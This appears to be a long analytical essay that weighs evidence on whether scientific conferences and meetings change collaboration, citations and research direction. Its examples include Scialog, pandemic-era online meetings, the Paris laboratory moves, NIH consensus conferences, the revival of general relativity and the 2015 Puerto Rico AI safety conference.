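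Papers also did not clearly benefit from sharing a session with a paper by an economist in the top 1 per cent of a ranking. Their estimated chance of publication was only 0.2 percentage points higher, though the data do not rule out a gain of nearly 5 points. In the published version, Gorodnichenko and colleagues report that the link between presenting and publishing well was strongest for prominent authors and for men, whereas De Leon and McQuillin had claimed that less prominent political scientists gained most.

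Seminars, where one speaker usually has the whole session, may do more to improve a paper than conference presentations. When Minondo analysed recent PhD candidates' conference presentations, seminars and individual comments together, only the seminars and comments predicted publication in a better journal. Comparing papers by the same author, he estimated that five more seminars and comments from seven more people were associated with a 47 per cent higher journal impact factor. The abstract of the published version gives 43 per cent.

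In the 2020 draft, Minondo leaned towards a causal reading. He argued that differences in comments and seminars between one author's papers are mostly random, after allowing for which paper the author chose to show employers. That is doubtful, because departments are more likely to invite someone whose paper is turning out well. Even if he is right, his result concerns the quality of the journal and does not show that more people used the paper's ideas.

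### What a citation shows

A citation may reflect real use, mere awareness or politeness. After the conference, the health-app researcher might build her next experiment on the sleep-tracker paper's method. She might list the paper with nine others in an introductory sentence, or cite it because she had lunch with the author. Each of these would count as one citation in the timetable study.

Head and colleagues have some evidence against politeness as the explanation for these citations. They had seen conference speakers encouraged to cite others in their session, so they checked whether presenting a paper at a conference made its author more likely to cite other participants. They found no significant effect, though their estimate was imprecise. They also found that personal ties mattered more for recent and little-cited papers. This fits with acquaintances passing on information, because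 loyalty alone would not obviously favour papers that are harder to find.

Another possibility is trust, since a mathematician who relies on a theorem needs its proof to be correct and may be more willing to use one by somebody whose work she knows. Head and colleagues also found that mathematicians were about four times as likely to cite someone if they had been that person's student, while advisers were about three times as likely to cite their former students. They see the difference as a sign that knowledge flows from teacher to student, but deference could also produce it.

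The meaning of a citation also varies by field. Mathematics papers cite 18 others on average, compared with 30 in economics and 45 to 51 in sociology, psychology, business and marketing. Head and colleagues believe that mathematicians discourage unnecessary citations, so an extra citation in a mathematics paper may be better evidence that the cited work was used.

A further problem is that the timetable study compares papers that compete for a listener's attention. If the health-app researcher cites the sleep-tracker paper because she heard the talk, she may leave out another paper that would have served her equally well. Talks could then change which papers people cite without increasing how much earlier research they use.

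Citations can also miss influence. A talk might persuade a listener to abandon a project that was not going to work, which would leave no paper in which to cite the talk. A listener may also adopt a speaker's way of framing a problem and forget where it came from.

Citations are especially poor evidence of research direction here, because the effects in the timetable study were largest for talks already close to the listener's subject, which gave the listener little reason to change course. A better test would be whether listeners' later papers moved closer in subject to the talks they were free to attend. Teplitskiy and colleagues had a suitable measure of distance, but they applied it only to papers listeners had published before the conference.

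## Meetings moved online during the pandemic

From spring 2020, organisers cancelled their meetings or held them by video. Emma Zajdela, who led the first Scialog studies, called this "a rare natural experiment" in Northwestern University's *Are conferences worth the time and money?* (2022). It tests the effect of physical presence, which is only part of what a meeting offers. Political scientists lost their whole meeting to Hurricane Isaac, whereas people at an online conference still hear talks, ask questions and join discussions. They miss the corridor conversations, the shared meals and the days away from home.

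If online and in-person meetings are followed by equally many collaborations, both formats may work. Or neither may work, and the participants would have found as many partners without any meeting. Comparing the two formats cannot show which explanation is right.

### Why 2020 and 2021 are poor years for a comparison

The pandemic changed much more than conferences. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on academic productivity* (2021) describes closed laboratories, delayed experiments and travel restrictions, any of which could reduce collaboration. Some changes may have increased it, since a chemist who can't enter her laboratory has more time to write proposals. The number of papers posted on arXiv each month did not change significantly, but this is weak evidence about whether conferences matter, because a conversation at a conference may take months or years to produce a paper.

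Moving online also changed who attended. *Ten Steps to Organize a Virtual Scientific Symposium* cites increases in attendance of 344 per cent among students and postdocs and 253 per cent among women. An online meeting with many more early-career researchers might produce fewer collaborations per person even if video worked as well as meeting in person.

Studies of later meetings avoid the effects of lockdowns, but selection is still a problem. *MEEhubs2024* describes a 2024 conference on microbial ecology where some people gathered in local hubs and others joined online. The online participants reported fewer formal scientific discussions, less recognition and fewer breaks from their daily routine. But people who join from home may do so because they have less time for a conference. Some people at the hubs already knew many of the others, so attending in person did not guarantee new contacts.

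### Scialog by video

The closest comparison of in-person and online conferences is *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024), by Zajdela, her former supervisor Daniel Abrams and colleagues. It covers nine Scialog conferences, four in person and five online, with more than 12,000 possible pairs of collaborators. RCSA, the funder that runs Scialog, says the conferences took place between 2015 and 2021 and had 573 participants. Three of the paper's authors work or have worked for RCSA. The two formats were similarly effective at forming teams.

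This is weaker evidence for video than it sounds, because Scialog's rules largely determine how many teams form. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* notes that the rules typically require teams of two or three, and reports that 45 of the 50 participants at a 2018 meeting on the chemistry of the cell formed 24 teams. If nobody teamed up with the same person twice, those teams contained 56 pairs, or 4.6 per cent of the 1,225 possible ones. Almost any format in which most people submitted a proposal would have produced a similar percentage.

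The comparison also covers only nine meetings. In the earlier study of four Scialogs, even in-person meetings had rates ranging from 3.5 to 6.3 per cent, so a comparison of four meetings with five could easily miss a true difference of a percentage point or two.

The share of participants who submitted a proposal did differ, at 88 per cent in person and 80 per cent online. RCSA shortened the online meetings from three days to two, which may have reduced submissions, but gave participants an extra week to write, which may have increased them. The online meetings also covered different subjects, and all took place during the pandemic. Scialog did not meet in person again until spring 2022, so there were no in-person meetings in the same months to compare them with.

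Interactions in assigned discussions predicted which scientists would team up better at online meetings than at in-person ones. RealKM's *Brain power* (2022) summarises an earlier analysis in which pairs who later teamed up were 1.6 times as likely as other pairs to have interacted in these sessions at in-person meetings, and twice as likely at online ones. The published paper also reports a significantly larger effect online. Using alternative schedules, as before, it attributes part of team formation in both formats to the assigned sessions.

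The effect was larger online because the assigned sessions were almost the only place to find a partner, which gave organisers more influence over who worked with whom. It does not mean that people talk better by video. At an in-person Scialog, two people who never shared a session can plan a project over dinner. RCSA tried a virtual "happy hour" online, but it was a mixed success because people were tired after a day on Zoom.

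Zajdela described online meetings as about half as effective as in-person ones at building community, which Northwestern Engineering's *Study Reveals Why In-Person Conferences Still Matter in a Virtual World* explains as getting to know a larger fraction of the other attendees. These acquaintances may matter later, when someone needs a partner for a future project, but a count of teams at the end of the week doesn't include them.

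RCSA went back to meeting in person. The European Association for Cancer Research, however, has held more than 35 virtual conferences since 2020 and now does so by choice (Kays, 2026, *Virtual conferences are no longer a compromise*). Both decisions could be right, since an association that wants to reach many people has different needs from a funder that wants 50 people to form teams.

### Small meetings and very large ones

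*Face-to-face or face-to-screen* also covers three March Meetings of the American Physical Society, which attract about 10,000 people. The online and in-person meetings again performed similarly. But Scialogs, both online and in person, were much more effective at starting collaborations than the physics meetings.

Part of any such gap can result from the size of the meeting alone. The 56 pairs at the 2018 Scialog gave each participant an average of about 2.2 partners. If participants at a meeting of 10,000 found the same average number of partners, they would form about 11,200 new pairs out of 50 million possible ones, or 0.02 per cent. The rate per possible pair would be 200 times lower than at Scialog, even though participants found just as many partners on average.

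The researchers avoided the worst of this problem by limiting the study to about 250,000 pairs of people who spoke in sessions at the physics meetings. But the studies still measure different outcomes. At Scialog, a team is a group that writes a proposal within days, while the physics data rely on publication records. In the Harvard experiment, the effect on applications did not carry over to papers.

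The meetings also differ in purpose, since a physicist may go to the March Meeting to present a result, see old colleagues or look for a job. A small meeting with assigned groups and a grant at the end is clearly a good way to start teams, but how much its size contributes is uncertain. The American Physical Society could test this by putting randomly selected March Meeting attendees into groups of four and offering them the same grants.

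### Longer distances, fewer citations

Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, looked for changes across science as a whole, using 1.6 million papers that 1.2 million authors posted on arXiv between 2000 and 2023. They studied remote work in general, including everyday work with colleagues, and their data do not show who attended conferences, either online or in person.

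Collaborations reached further after the pandemic began. The share of co-author pairs who worked at different institutions fell from 2015 to 2021 and then rose markedly. The average distance between co-authors had been growing for two decades and grew faster after 2021. To measure how much distance discourages collaboration, Venturini and colleagues fitted a model in which, for two different institutions:

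> chance of a joint paper is proportional to √(strength of one × strength of the other) ÷ (distance + 100)^α

An institution's strength is the amount of collaborative work it produces. A higher α means that distance matters more. If α were 0.5, for example, two institutions 3,900 km apart would be half as likely to write a paper together as two equally strong ones 900 km apart. The fitted α was roughly stable until about 2018, rose sharply until 2021 and then fell until the end of 2023.

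The timing makes the cause uncertain. Distance seems to have mattered more during the first year without travel, when people were learning to use video calls. Many papers from that year reported work that began earlier, so some delay makes sense. But by 2022 and 2023 people were travelling again and may have met their distant co-authors in person.

By contrast, average first-year citations to papers that weren't about COVID-19 rose until 2020 and then declined. Venturini and colleagues suggest that research suffered from the loss of spontaneous in-person contact. But they had no comparison group that kept meeting in person, and closed laboratories or exhaustion could also have made papers worse. They also don't report whether citations fell further for distant teams than for colleagues at the same institution, which would be useful to know.

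Research by the economist Carl Frey and colleagues also found that remote teams are less likely to make big breakthroughs, according to Physics World's *Get offline and meet in person to make breakthroughs, claims study*. Lingfei Wu, one of Frey's co-authors, told the science writer Katherine Wright that scientists who collaborate online more often contribute technical advances than disruptive changes. But remote and local teams may differ in other ways. For example, people may set up a remote team because a project is routine enough to divide between two sites.

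### How teams can form equally well and achieve less

Scialog's result and the fall in citations are compatible, because the number of teams that start is a poor guide to what they later produce. Video may be good enough for choosing a partner but worse for thinking of something new to do together. Brucks and Levav found a similar split in *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (2022). Groups on video generated fewer ideas than groups in person but were no worse at choosing which to pursue. Using measures of eye gaze and memory, they attribute the difference to the screen, which holds people's attention and narrows their thinking.

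Average impact can also fall even if no collaboration gets worse. Suppose scientists write 100 papers a year with an average of five citations each, and video calls then allow distant colleagues to write another 25 with an average of two. The overall average falls from 5 to 4.4, although total citations rise from 500 to 550. Venturini and colleagues found more distant collaboration and lower average citations, which is consistent with both this explanation and a real decline in quality.

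Data from Scialog could help decide between these explanations. Abrams says his group has records of every paper that the participants and their teams published after the meetings. If the online teams' papers were less original or less cited than the in-person teams' papers, screens would be a more likely cause, though the pandemic would still complicate the comparison.

### Trust and tacit knowledge

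Some sociologists think all these measures miss the main value of meeting in person. *Scientific conferences, socialization, and the Covid-19 pandemic* (Collins, Leonard-Clarke and Mason-Wilkes, 2023) contrasts two views of how scientists communicate. In the first, they exchange information, and a video link is enough. In the second, they learn a field somewhat as people learn a language, by spending time with those who already speak it. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge (skills and assumptions that nobody writes down), such as how to run a delicate experiment or whose results to doubt.

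The second part of the argument is about trust. Travelling overseas for a meeting shows commitment, and people who have eaten together can disagree without falling out. Collins and colleagues think this matters most in what they call adventurous science, where the claims are new and contested. Their main example is the search for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. For about half a century, many physicists doubted that anyone could detect them. Online meetings should work much better for routine fields with settled methods.

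Collins and Mason-Wilkes (2023) surveyed physicists for *Do Conferences Still Matter?* in April 2020 and again that November. In April, 41 gravitational-wave researchers and 35 researchers in photonics, the science of light, replied. In November, 35 of the first group and 21 of the second replied again. The photonics group is more interesting because many of its members had wanted fewer conferences. In January 2020, before the lockdowns, 1,100 photonics researchers had met in local groups linked by video. Yet by November both groups valued face-to-face conferences more, and said the move online had made it harder to build trusting relationships and develop new lines of research.

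That last complaint concerns research direction, but it is an opinion people formed while shut in at home. The respondents had attended about five conferences a year and reported two or three valuable encounters for every ten conferences. At that rate, each of them would miss less than one such encounter in six months without conferences, which is very little to base a judgement on.

If the argument is right, newcomers should also suffer first, since established scientists can rely on people they already know. A larger survey, *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers’ career prospects*, gives this some support. Of 780 early-career researchers, 67.5 per cent thought the pandemic had harmed their ability to network, and 58 per cent of a similar number thought it had harmed their ability to find collaborators. About a fifth reported a benefit on each question. Younger respondents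 were more negative than older ones, but all of them were judging the pandemic as a whole rather than online meetings specifically.

In Scialog's online teams, strangers agreed to write joint proposals after two days on video. This is evidence against the strongest form of the argument, that people need to meet in person before they will commit to working together. But most of them were already faculty members in the United States or Canada, so they had learned their fields in person, and applying for seed money is a small risk. The weaker sense of community online is closer to what Collins and colleagues would expect.

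The fall in citations gives limited support to the theory of Collins and colleagues. They expect the most serious damage to appear only when a generation has grown up without personal networks, but this decline began in 2020, mostly among scientists who already had them. The long delay also makes the theory hard to refute. A test could follow people who began their doctorates in 2020 and compare them with those who began a few years earlier or later. If the theory is right, the 2020 group should have lasting trouble in a field like gravitational-wave physics, and little or none in the more routine parts of molecular biology.

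## Evidence that meetings change what researchers study

The physicists who said in 2020 that online meetings made it harder to develop new lines of research may have been right. Checking this would require measuring what they studied before and after meetings moved online, and estimating how much their research topics would have changed anyway.

### What counts as a change of direction

A researcher changes direction when the subjects of her work change for longer than a single paper or grant. For example, the share of an ecologist's papers about wildfires might rise from 10 to 40 per cent.

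For a whole field, the corresponding figure is a topic's share of all papers, grants or researchers. A simple count can be misleading because nearly every topic's count rises in a growing field. If ecologists go from publishing 1,000 papers a year to 2,000, while papers on wildfires increase from 50 to 80, the topic's share falls from 5 to 4 per cent.

Studies can track what scientists work on through standard keywords, which are consistent across thousands of papers but miss topics too new to have one. The wording of papers reflects new topics sooner, though two groups can use the same words for different problems. Grant applications show a change years before publications do, but some reflect only what funders were offering. Chai and Freeman found that attendees with typical records later shared more of their meeting's keywords. Teplitskiy and colleagues used wording to show that talks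 mostly drew citations from people already working on similar subjects. Neither result shows that anyone changed research direction.

If a scientist's work is compared with the rest of her field, she can appear to change direction when only the field has moved. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of scientists during the rise of deep learning, avoids this by comparing each scientist's work with her own earlier papers. It also sorts papers into 30 topics to check that its results do not merely reflect some topics going out of fashion. Scientists who stayed closer to their earlier work had less impact but published slightly more, and both patterns remained after allowing for topic.

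Whether researchers appear to have changed topic can depend on how finely a study divides topics. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) compares researchers who moved away from conferences on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, with those who stayed. With broad categories, both groups seemed to have hardly changed topic, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means an identical mix of topics. But about 74 per cent of the papers fell into a single category, "Artificial Intelligence". With finer categories, the researchers who moved had clearly changed topic more than those who stayed.

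An analysis described in RPI's *Advancing the Science of Science* (2017) found that few scientists move away from their original focus, and that those who do so change gradually and tend to keep working on favourite topics. A study of one workshop with 50 participants might therefore include only a handful who really changed their focus.

*Become a better you* (2021) examines the publication records of more than 14,000 scientists and finds that bigger changes in research direction went with larger gains in citations. But scientists may be more likely to change direction when they already have a promising idea in the new area. So if researchers who move into a field after a workshop do well there, the workshop may have caused neither the move nor the success.

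### Few direct tests

*Virtual academic conferencing* (2024), a review of research from 1984 to 2021, describes studies of the functions, development and impact of conferences as "weakly developed". More recent studies have mostly measured collaboration and citations, and it is hard to find any that track the research topics of both conference attendees and comparable people who did not attend.

The most direct evidence that meetings change what researchers study is the Harvard experiment, in which some scientists picked up keywords from people they had talked to. However, everyone in the experiment attended the event, so it cannot compare attendees with non-attendees. Most of the other evidence about research direction comes from settings that resemble a conference in some respects, such as neighbouring laboratories, targeted grants and official statements by experts.

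### Laboratories forced to move

The strongest evidence that contact changes what scientists study comes from the Jussieu campus in Paris. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) examines laboratory moves made there so that asbestos could be removed from the buildings. From 1997, a separate public body moved laboratories in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice and with little regard for whom the scientists wanted as neighbours. By 2010 the moves had put 383 pairs of laboratories in the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one.

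Catalini used difference-in-differences to compare each pair before and after a move with pairs whose distance had not changed. To measure research direction, he looked at how far two laboratories cited the same work:

> similarity = sum of (A's citations of each work × B's citations of it) ÷ (size of A's list × size of B's list)

The "size" of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Suppose laboratory A cites one article three times and a second article four times, while laboratory B cites the second article four times and a third article three times. They overlap only on the second article, which contributes 4 × 4 = 16. Each list has a size of 5, so their similarity is 16 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.64. If B had cited the first article three times instead of the third, the score would be 1. Catalini left out papers that the two laboratories wrote together because those papers would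 automatically have made the laboratories look alike.

After five or more years as neighbours, laboratories were 20 per cent more similar in the work they cited. Applied to the average score of 0.17, that would be a rise to about 0.21. Their keywords also became more alike, and they were more likely to start publishing in journals that only their neighbour had used before. The overlap in citations did not rise until at least two years after the move.

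Laboratories that the moves separated became less similar in their research, even though they had cited unusually similar work in the two years before. But Catalini found no clear fall in how often they wrote papers together. Contact may therefore have a more lasting effect on collaboration than on research direction.

The moves were not random, but the laboratories probably didn't arrange them to suit their research plans, because collaboration between future neighbours did not start to rise before the move. After a move, the chance that new neighbours would write a paper together in a given year rose by about 1.5 percentage points, around 3.5 times the average of 0.4 per cent for all pairs.

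Nearby collaborations also displaced distant ones. While a laboratory was away from its original location, collaborations with nearby laboratories rose as a share of its work on campus, but those with distant laboratories fell by more than twice as much. Catalini suggests that the new neighbours were a worse match than the ones scientists would have chosen.

The results show that contact can change research direction, but five years next door is far more contact than a conference, which lasts less than a week. Catalini thinks conferences could encourage exchange between disciplines more cheaply than moving laboratories, but that they may be less effective than longer periods together. If former neighbours drift apart once separated, a week's influence might fade quickly unless people keep meeting.

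Laboratories can also converge without changing the overall research agenda. If a chemistry laboratory takes up some of its neighbour's physics and the physicists take up some chemistry, their work becomes more alike, but each subject's share of the campus's effort may stay the same.

### What it costs to change topic

A scientist who changes topic has to learn new literature and methods, and some of her old expertise loses its value. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to compensate scientists for this, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own subjects, but it also runs competitions for research on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children.

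His method infers the cost from which competitions scientists enter. Suppose two competitions are equally easy to win. One is close to a group's existing work and offers $2 million, and the other is further from it and offers $6 million. If the same share of the group enters each, the extra distance costs them about $4 million.

*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Myers's earlier summary of the research, estimated that scientists would have to expect roughly $4 million to change their work by 30 per cent. Changes of that size were common in the data, but the sum is much larger than any of the NIH's usual grants. The abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the figure at an extra $1 million a year for a change of one standard deviation, described there as "a qualitatively small difference". The abstract of the published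 paper says only that even a small change requires substantial funding.

The exact price depends on Myers's model, but the raw data show the same pattern. Scientists were far more likely to apply when a competition resembled their previous work, and the amount of money mattered much less. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

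Myers also tested whether the grants changed the winners' research. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the competition's topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

If a large grant changes a scientist's direction for only a few years, a survey one year after a workshop cannot show that the workshop's effect will last. A change of topic that depended on grants announced at the workshop may end when those grants run out.

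Meetings could still change what scientists study despite this high price. The NIH competitions compensated scientists for the difficulty of changing topic, whereas a meeting might make the change easier, for example by introducing a biologist to a statistician who has the skills she lacks. A meeting might also convince her that the new topic is more important or more tractable than she had thought, so she would need less money to take it up. And Myers studied established biomedical scientists, many of whom have specialised staff and equipment. A mathematician or a first-year doctoral student would probably need much less money to change topic.

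### Conferences that issued official advice

From the late 1970s, the NIH held Consensus Development Conferences, at which a panel of experts heard evidence on a disputed medical question and published recommendations. These were meant to guide researchers as well as doctors and the public, so the conferences can be used to test whether a meeting that agrees on a position changes what others do.

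In *Impact of the National Institutes of Health Consensus Development Program*, Portnoy, Miller and colleagues studied six conferences held between 1998 and 2001. For the three years before and the three years after each conference, they counted the NIH's calls for proposals on its topic and grants for projects that scientists had proposed themselves. The total rose for five of the six topics and stayed the same for the other. When they counted only initiatives that NIH staff had identified, the total rose for two. They conclude that the conferences appear to stimulate research, but say that establishing cause and effect would require better data.

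The study has no comparison topics, which is a serious problem because the NIH's competitive awards grew by a third, from 10,493 in 1996 to 13,971 in 1999. If a topic went from 30 projects to 36 over a similar period, it would have grown by 20 per cent, but its share of the total would have fallen. The NIH's institutes also sponsored the conferences, and an institute may hold one on a subject it already plans to fund.

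Other studies examined whether doctors followed the recommendations. The research organisation RAND reviewed the records of 2,770 patients at ten hospitals in Washington state, covering four conferences. The physician Harold Sox gives these examples of how often doctors provided the recommended care. The first two columns cover the two years before each conference, and the last covers a year that began nine months after it.

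| Recommended care | Two years before | Year before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of the breast and nearby lymph nodes for early breast cancer | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| Oestrogen-receptor test for breast cancer | 54% | 78% | 86% |
| Trial of labour after an earlier caesarean | 6% | 11% | 29% |
| Coronary angiography for unstable angina | 14% | 29% | 24% |

Of these four, only the oestrogen-receptor test was significantly more common after the conference than in the two previous years combined. Sox, in *Effectiveness Research and Changing Physician Practice Patterns*, takes this as a sign that the conference made a difference, but 24 of the 32 points of increase came before the conference. Trials of labour rose more afterwards than before, but this could have been due to chance. Across all the recommendations RAND studied, practice was already moving in the recommended direction before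 the conferences, and it moved more slowly after them.

A later conference on breast cancer shows how much the conclusion can depend on how researchers account for an existing trend. In June 1990 an NIH panel recommended breast-conserving surgery for most women with early cancer. Lazovich, White and colleagues (1997), in *Change in the use of breast-conserving surgery in western Washington*, studied 13,541 patients. The share of women with stage I cancer who had this surgery rose from 44.8 per cent between April 1985 and the conference to 54.9 per cent afterwards. For stage II cancer it rose from 25.8 to 35.2 per cent. Differences between counties and between types of hospital also narrowed, and Lazovich and colleagues credit the conference with part of the change.

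Du, Freeman and Syblik (2000), in *What drove changes in the use of breast conserving surgery*, used monthly figures for 169,466 women in nine areas of the United States to separate a sudden jump from a gradual trend. Use of the operation was already rising by about a quarter of a percentage point a month before the conference, and it continued to rise at about the same rate afterwards. Use also jumped by 2.4 percentage points at the time of the panel's statement, about as much as nine months of the trend. The midpoints of Lazovich and colleagues' two periods are more than four years apart, so a similar trend in western Washington could account for most or all of the 10-point rise there.

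Other events had larger immediate effects. Use of the operation jumped by 5.5 points after the report of a clinical trial and fell by 3.6 points when Nancy Reagan, then First Lady, chose to have a mastectomy. Du and colleagues describe both effects as abrupt but temporary.

Unlike researchers who attend a meeting, most of the doctors only read or heard about the recommendations, and patients and hospitals also influence what doctors do. Researchers may respond more readily to a meeting they attended. But their habits, equipment and training also favour continuing as before, and the medical studies show how easily people can credit a conference with a change that was already happening.

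### The revival of general relativity

Historical cases better show how a meeting might change a whole field, because they cover decades. One of the best known is the revival of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which most physicists had neglected since the mid-1920s. Physicists met in Bern in 1955 to mark 50 years of relativity, and again in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in 1957 to discuss the role of gravitation in physics. These became the first two meetings in an international series. By 1970 general relativity was one of the most exciting areas of physics, and people often credit the two meetings with starting the revival.

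According to Physics Today's *Einsteinian ebbs and flows*, plenty of people worked on general relativity between 1920 and 1950, before its revival, but generally alone and on questions far from the centre of physics. Many were trying to replace it with a more general theory. From the later 1950s, researchers had more contact with each other, and more of them turned to the theory's physical consequences, such as gravitational waves.

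A project at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, involving Roberto Lalli and Dirk Wintergrün, mapped how the collaboration network of 971 scientists changed between 1925 and 1970. The researchers linked two people if they had written a paper together, collaborated in some other way or worked at the same institution, or if one had supervised or influenced the other early in their career. The network became much more connected between the mid-1950s and the early 1960s.

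The network had already changed when quasars were discovered in 1963, which rules out the popular explanation that their discovery started the revival. Quasars are extremely bright, distant objects that gave astronomers a reason to care about strong gravity, and new observations helped the field grow later. The researchers also argue that the revival was not simply a by-product of physics expanding after the Second World War, although more money and more young physicists must have made it easier.

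The timing fits the claim that the meetings mattered but does not prove it. No link in the network represents attending the same conference, so the map cannot show whether people who went to Bern or Chapel Hill became better connected than those who did not. The researchers also used conference proceedings to find some of the scientists, so they may have missed more people from the years before the field had regular conferences. That would make the earlier network look sparser than it was.

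Some physicists were already moving towards relativity, and funders were taking an interest. John Wheeler, who had made his name in nuclear physics, began teaching the subject at Princeton in 1952, three years before the Bern conference. Agnew Bahnson, an industrialist interested in gravity, had paid for the institute in Chapel Hill that hosted the 1957 meeting, and the US Air Force supported the meeting itself. Wheeler's students and Bahnson's support for the institute would still have been there without the 1957 meeting.

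The Chapel Hill meeting's clearest contribution was an argument that gravitational waves are real. Physicists disagreed about whether they were just a feature of the mathematics. At the meeting, Richard Feynman pointed out that a passing wave would make beads slide along a rough stick, and that the friction would heat the stick, so the wave must carry energy. This helped turn a philosophical dispute into a question that physicists could try to answer by experiment. Someone might have made the same argument in a journal a year or two later, but perhaps without reaching so many skeptics at once.

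The meetings therefore probably sped up the revival and helped give it a common set of problems, but they are much less likely to have caused it by themselves. Even a rough estimate of their effect would require comparing the later work of attendees with that of relativists who did not attend, but the two groups would have influenced each other within a few years.

### Redirecting a field or registering a shift

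One view of this evidence is that meetings redirect fields by helping researchers coordinate on what to study. A topic may be worth taking up only if others do so too, because a lone researcher will struggle to find reviewers, collaborators and jobs for her students. Suppose ten laboratories would each switch to a new problem if at least five others did. If none of them knows what the others think, all ten may keep working on their current problems. A single meeting where they compare plans could lead them all to switch by changing what they expect each other to do, even if nobody's opinion of the new problem changes.

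This could explain why a short meeting might have a large effect even though changing topics is so hard. It also fits the case of general relativity, where people with related interests had been working separately. But it applies only when enough people are already willing to change topics, so a panel or conference that tries to set priorities for an unwilling field is much less likely to succeed.

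The opposing view is that meetings mostly reflect shifts already under way. *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Scientific Collaboration Networks* (2013) gives an example involving collaboration. It compared scientists who attended a seminar with invited scientists who did not. Attendees already had a larger share of their collaborations within the group before the seminar. They still did afterwards, but there was no lasting increase.

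Evidence from natural language processing also fits this view. Researchers who moved to other conferences had changed topic more than those who stayed, possibly because they chose conferences to suit their new interests. The new conferences may also have influenced them, and the comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

For established researchers, the second view has better support. They seldom change topic, and it takes a lot of money to get them to. The medical studies have the clearest data from before the conferences, and they show that much of the change had already begun. But a meeting that reflects a shift can also speed it up, and evidence from the Paris laboratories shows that contact can change what scientists read and cite if it lasts long enough.

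Newcomers can also change a field's agenda, even if no established researcher changes topic. Suppose a field has 1,000 people, 5 per cent of whom work on a neglected problem, and each year 50 people retire and 50 join. If a fifth of the newcomers choose the problem and nobody else changes topic, after ten years 100 of the 500 newcomers and about 25 of the 500 people who remain from before will be working on it, raising its share from 5 to 12.5 per cent. A meeting might contribute by persuading a few professors to offer projects on the problem, or by making it look like a respectable choice to students who were not there. A study that followed only attendees would miss most of that effect.

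## What is claimed for AI safety gatherings, and on what record

AI safety has grown almost entirely through newcomers. In mid-2014, fewer than five people worked full-time on alignment, the problem of giving advanced AI systems the goals their makers intend. That count comes from *An Astounding Year* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. Companies, universities and governments now employ people to work on AI safety, and some people who attended AI safety gatherings credit those events with part of the growth. The boldest claims concern a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015 and a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in 2023. The most detailed survey data come from Effective Altruism Global, a conference series that many AI safety researchers attend.

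### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, then a new non-profit, held its conference from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, where Charpentier and Doudna had met four years earlier. The group photograph in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows about 80 people, including the founders of the AI company DeepMind, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The programme covered law, economics, how soon human-level AI might arrive, and what might happen if machines rapidly became far more intelligent than people. It also left more than two hours on each of the two full days for informal groups on the beach, which gave participants much more chance to talk than an ordinary conference session does.

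MIRI's post, published six months later, called the conference the "turning point" for the field. Its writer expected some people to one day see the event as the "birthplace of the field of AI alignment". The writer had arrived expecting to answer objections to the idea that smarter-than-human machines pose a serious risk, but found a consensus forming that there was work to do.

MIRI had reasons to think well of the conference. Its staff attended, it received $300,000 of the grants that followed, and it published the post the day before starting a fundraising campaign. The writer also gave donors a more modest view of the conference's effect, saying that much of the field's momentum could plausibly come from earlier summits, blogs and research.

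An open letter and research grants followed quickly. Russell, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Daniel Dewey of Oxford drafted the letter, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and a longer document on research priorities. More than 5,000 people signed the letter, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group where Bostrom and Dewey worked. The Oxford group also described Musk's $10 million donation for research grants as an outcome of the conference. By August, the Future of Life Institute had chosen 37 teams to share about $7 million, according to its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

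MIRI also reported that AI researchers were taking notice. Two leading AI conferences were planning their first sessions on AI safety, and AAAI, the main scientific society in AI, had held its first workshop on safety and ethics. But AAAI held its annual meeting only about three weeks after the Puerto Rico conference, so the organisers must have planned the workshop beforehand.

### What was happening without the conference

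Interest in the subject was already rising. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argues that people could lose control of a machine much more intelligent than they are. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates growing mainstream attention, including from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, to the same year. It lists the conference as one of several events of 2015, alongside the founding of OpenAI. Machine learning had also progressed substantially in the preceding years, which gave researchers another reason to think about where it was heading.

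Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who sat on the scientific committee, had chaired an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI years earlier. The consensus that surprised MIRI's writer may have formed that weekend, or the people invited may already have agreed. Even if they had, the conference could have mattered, because researchers who were privately worried may have learned that respected colleagues were too. Outsiders can't check who changed their mind, because the organisers admitted no journalists and shared nobody's statements without permission.

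A conference can look more influential than it was if people delay work until after it. This happened at GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which the funder Open Philanthropy grew. GiveWell's staff had discussed AI risk informally for several years. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) explains that they largely paused their investigation when they heard about the conference, attended it, and then resumed. Some of their work on AI therefore came after January 2015 partly because they had waited for the conference. Without it, they might have reached the same view a few months earlier.

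Open Philanthropy might also have decided against funding the field. Before the pause, it had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists seemed to engage so little with the arguments about AI risk. Meeting leading computer scientists who took the risks seriously could have removed a real doubt. In the end, it added about $1.2 million to the grants programme.

GiveWell was less sure what the open letter's signatures meant. The priorities document covered many subjects besides losing control of advanced AI, so some people may have signed without meaning to endorse research on that problem. Signing also takes only a minute and doesn't commit anyone to changing their own research.

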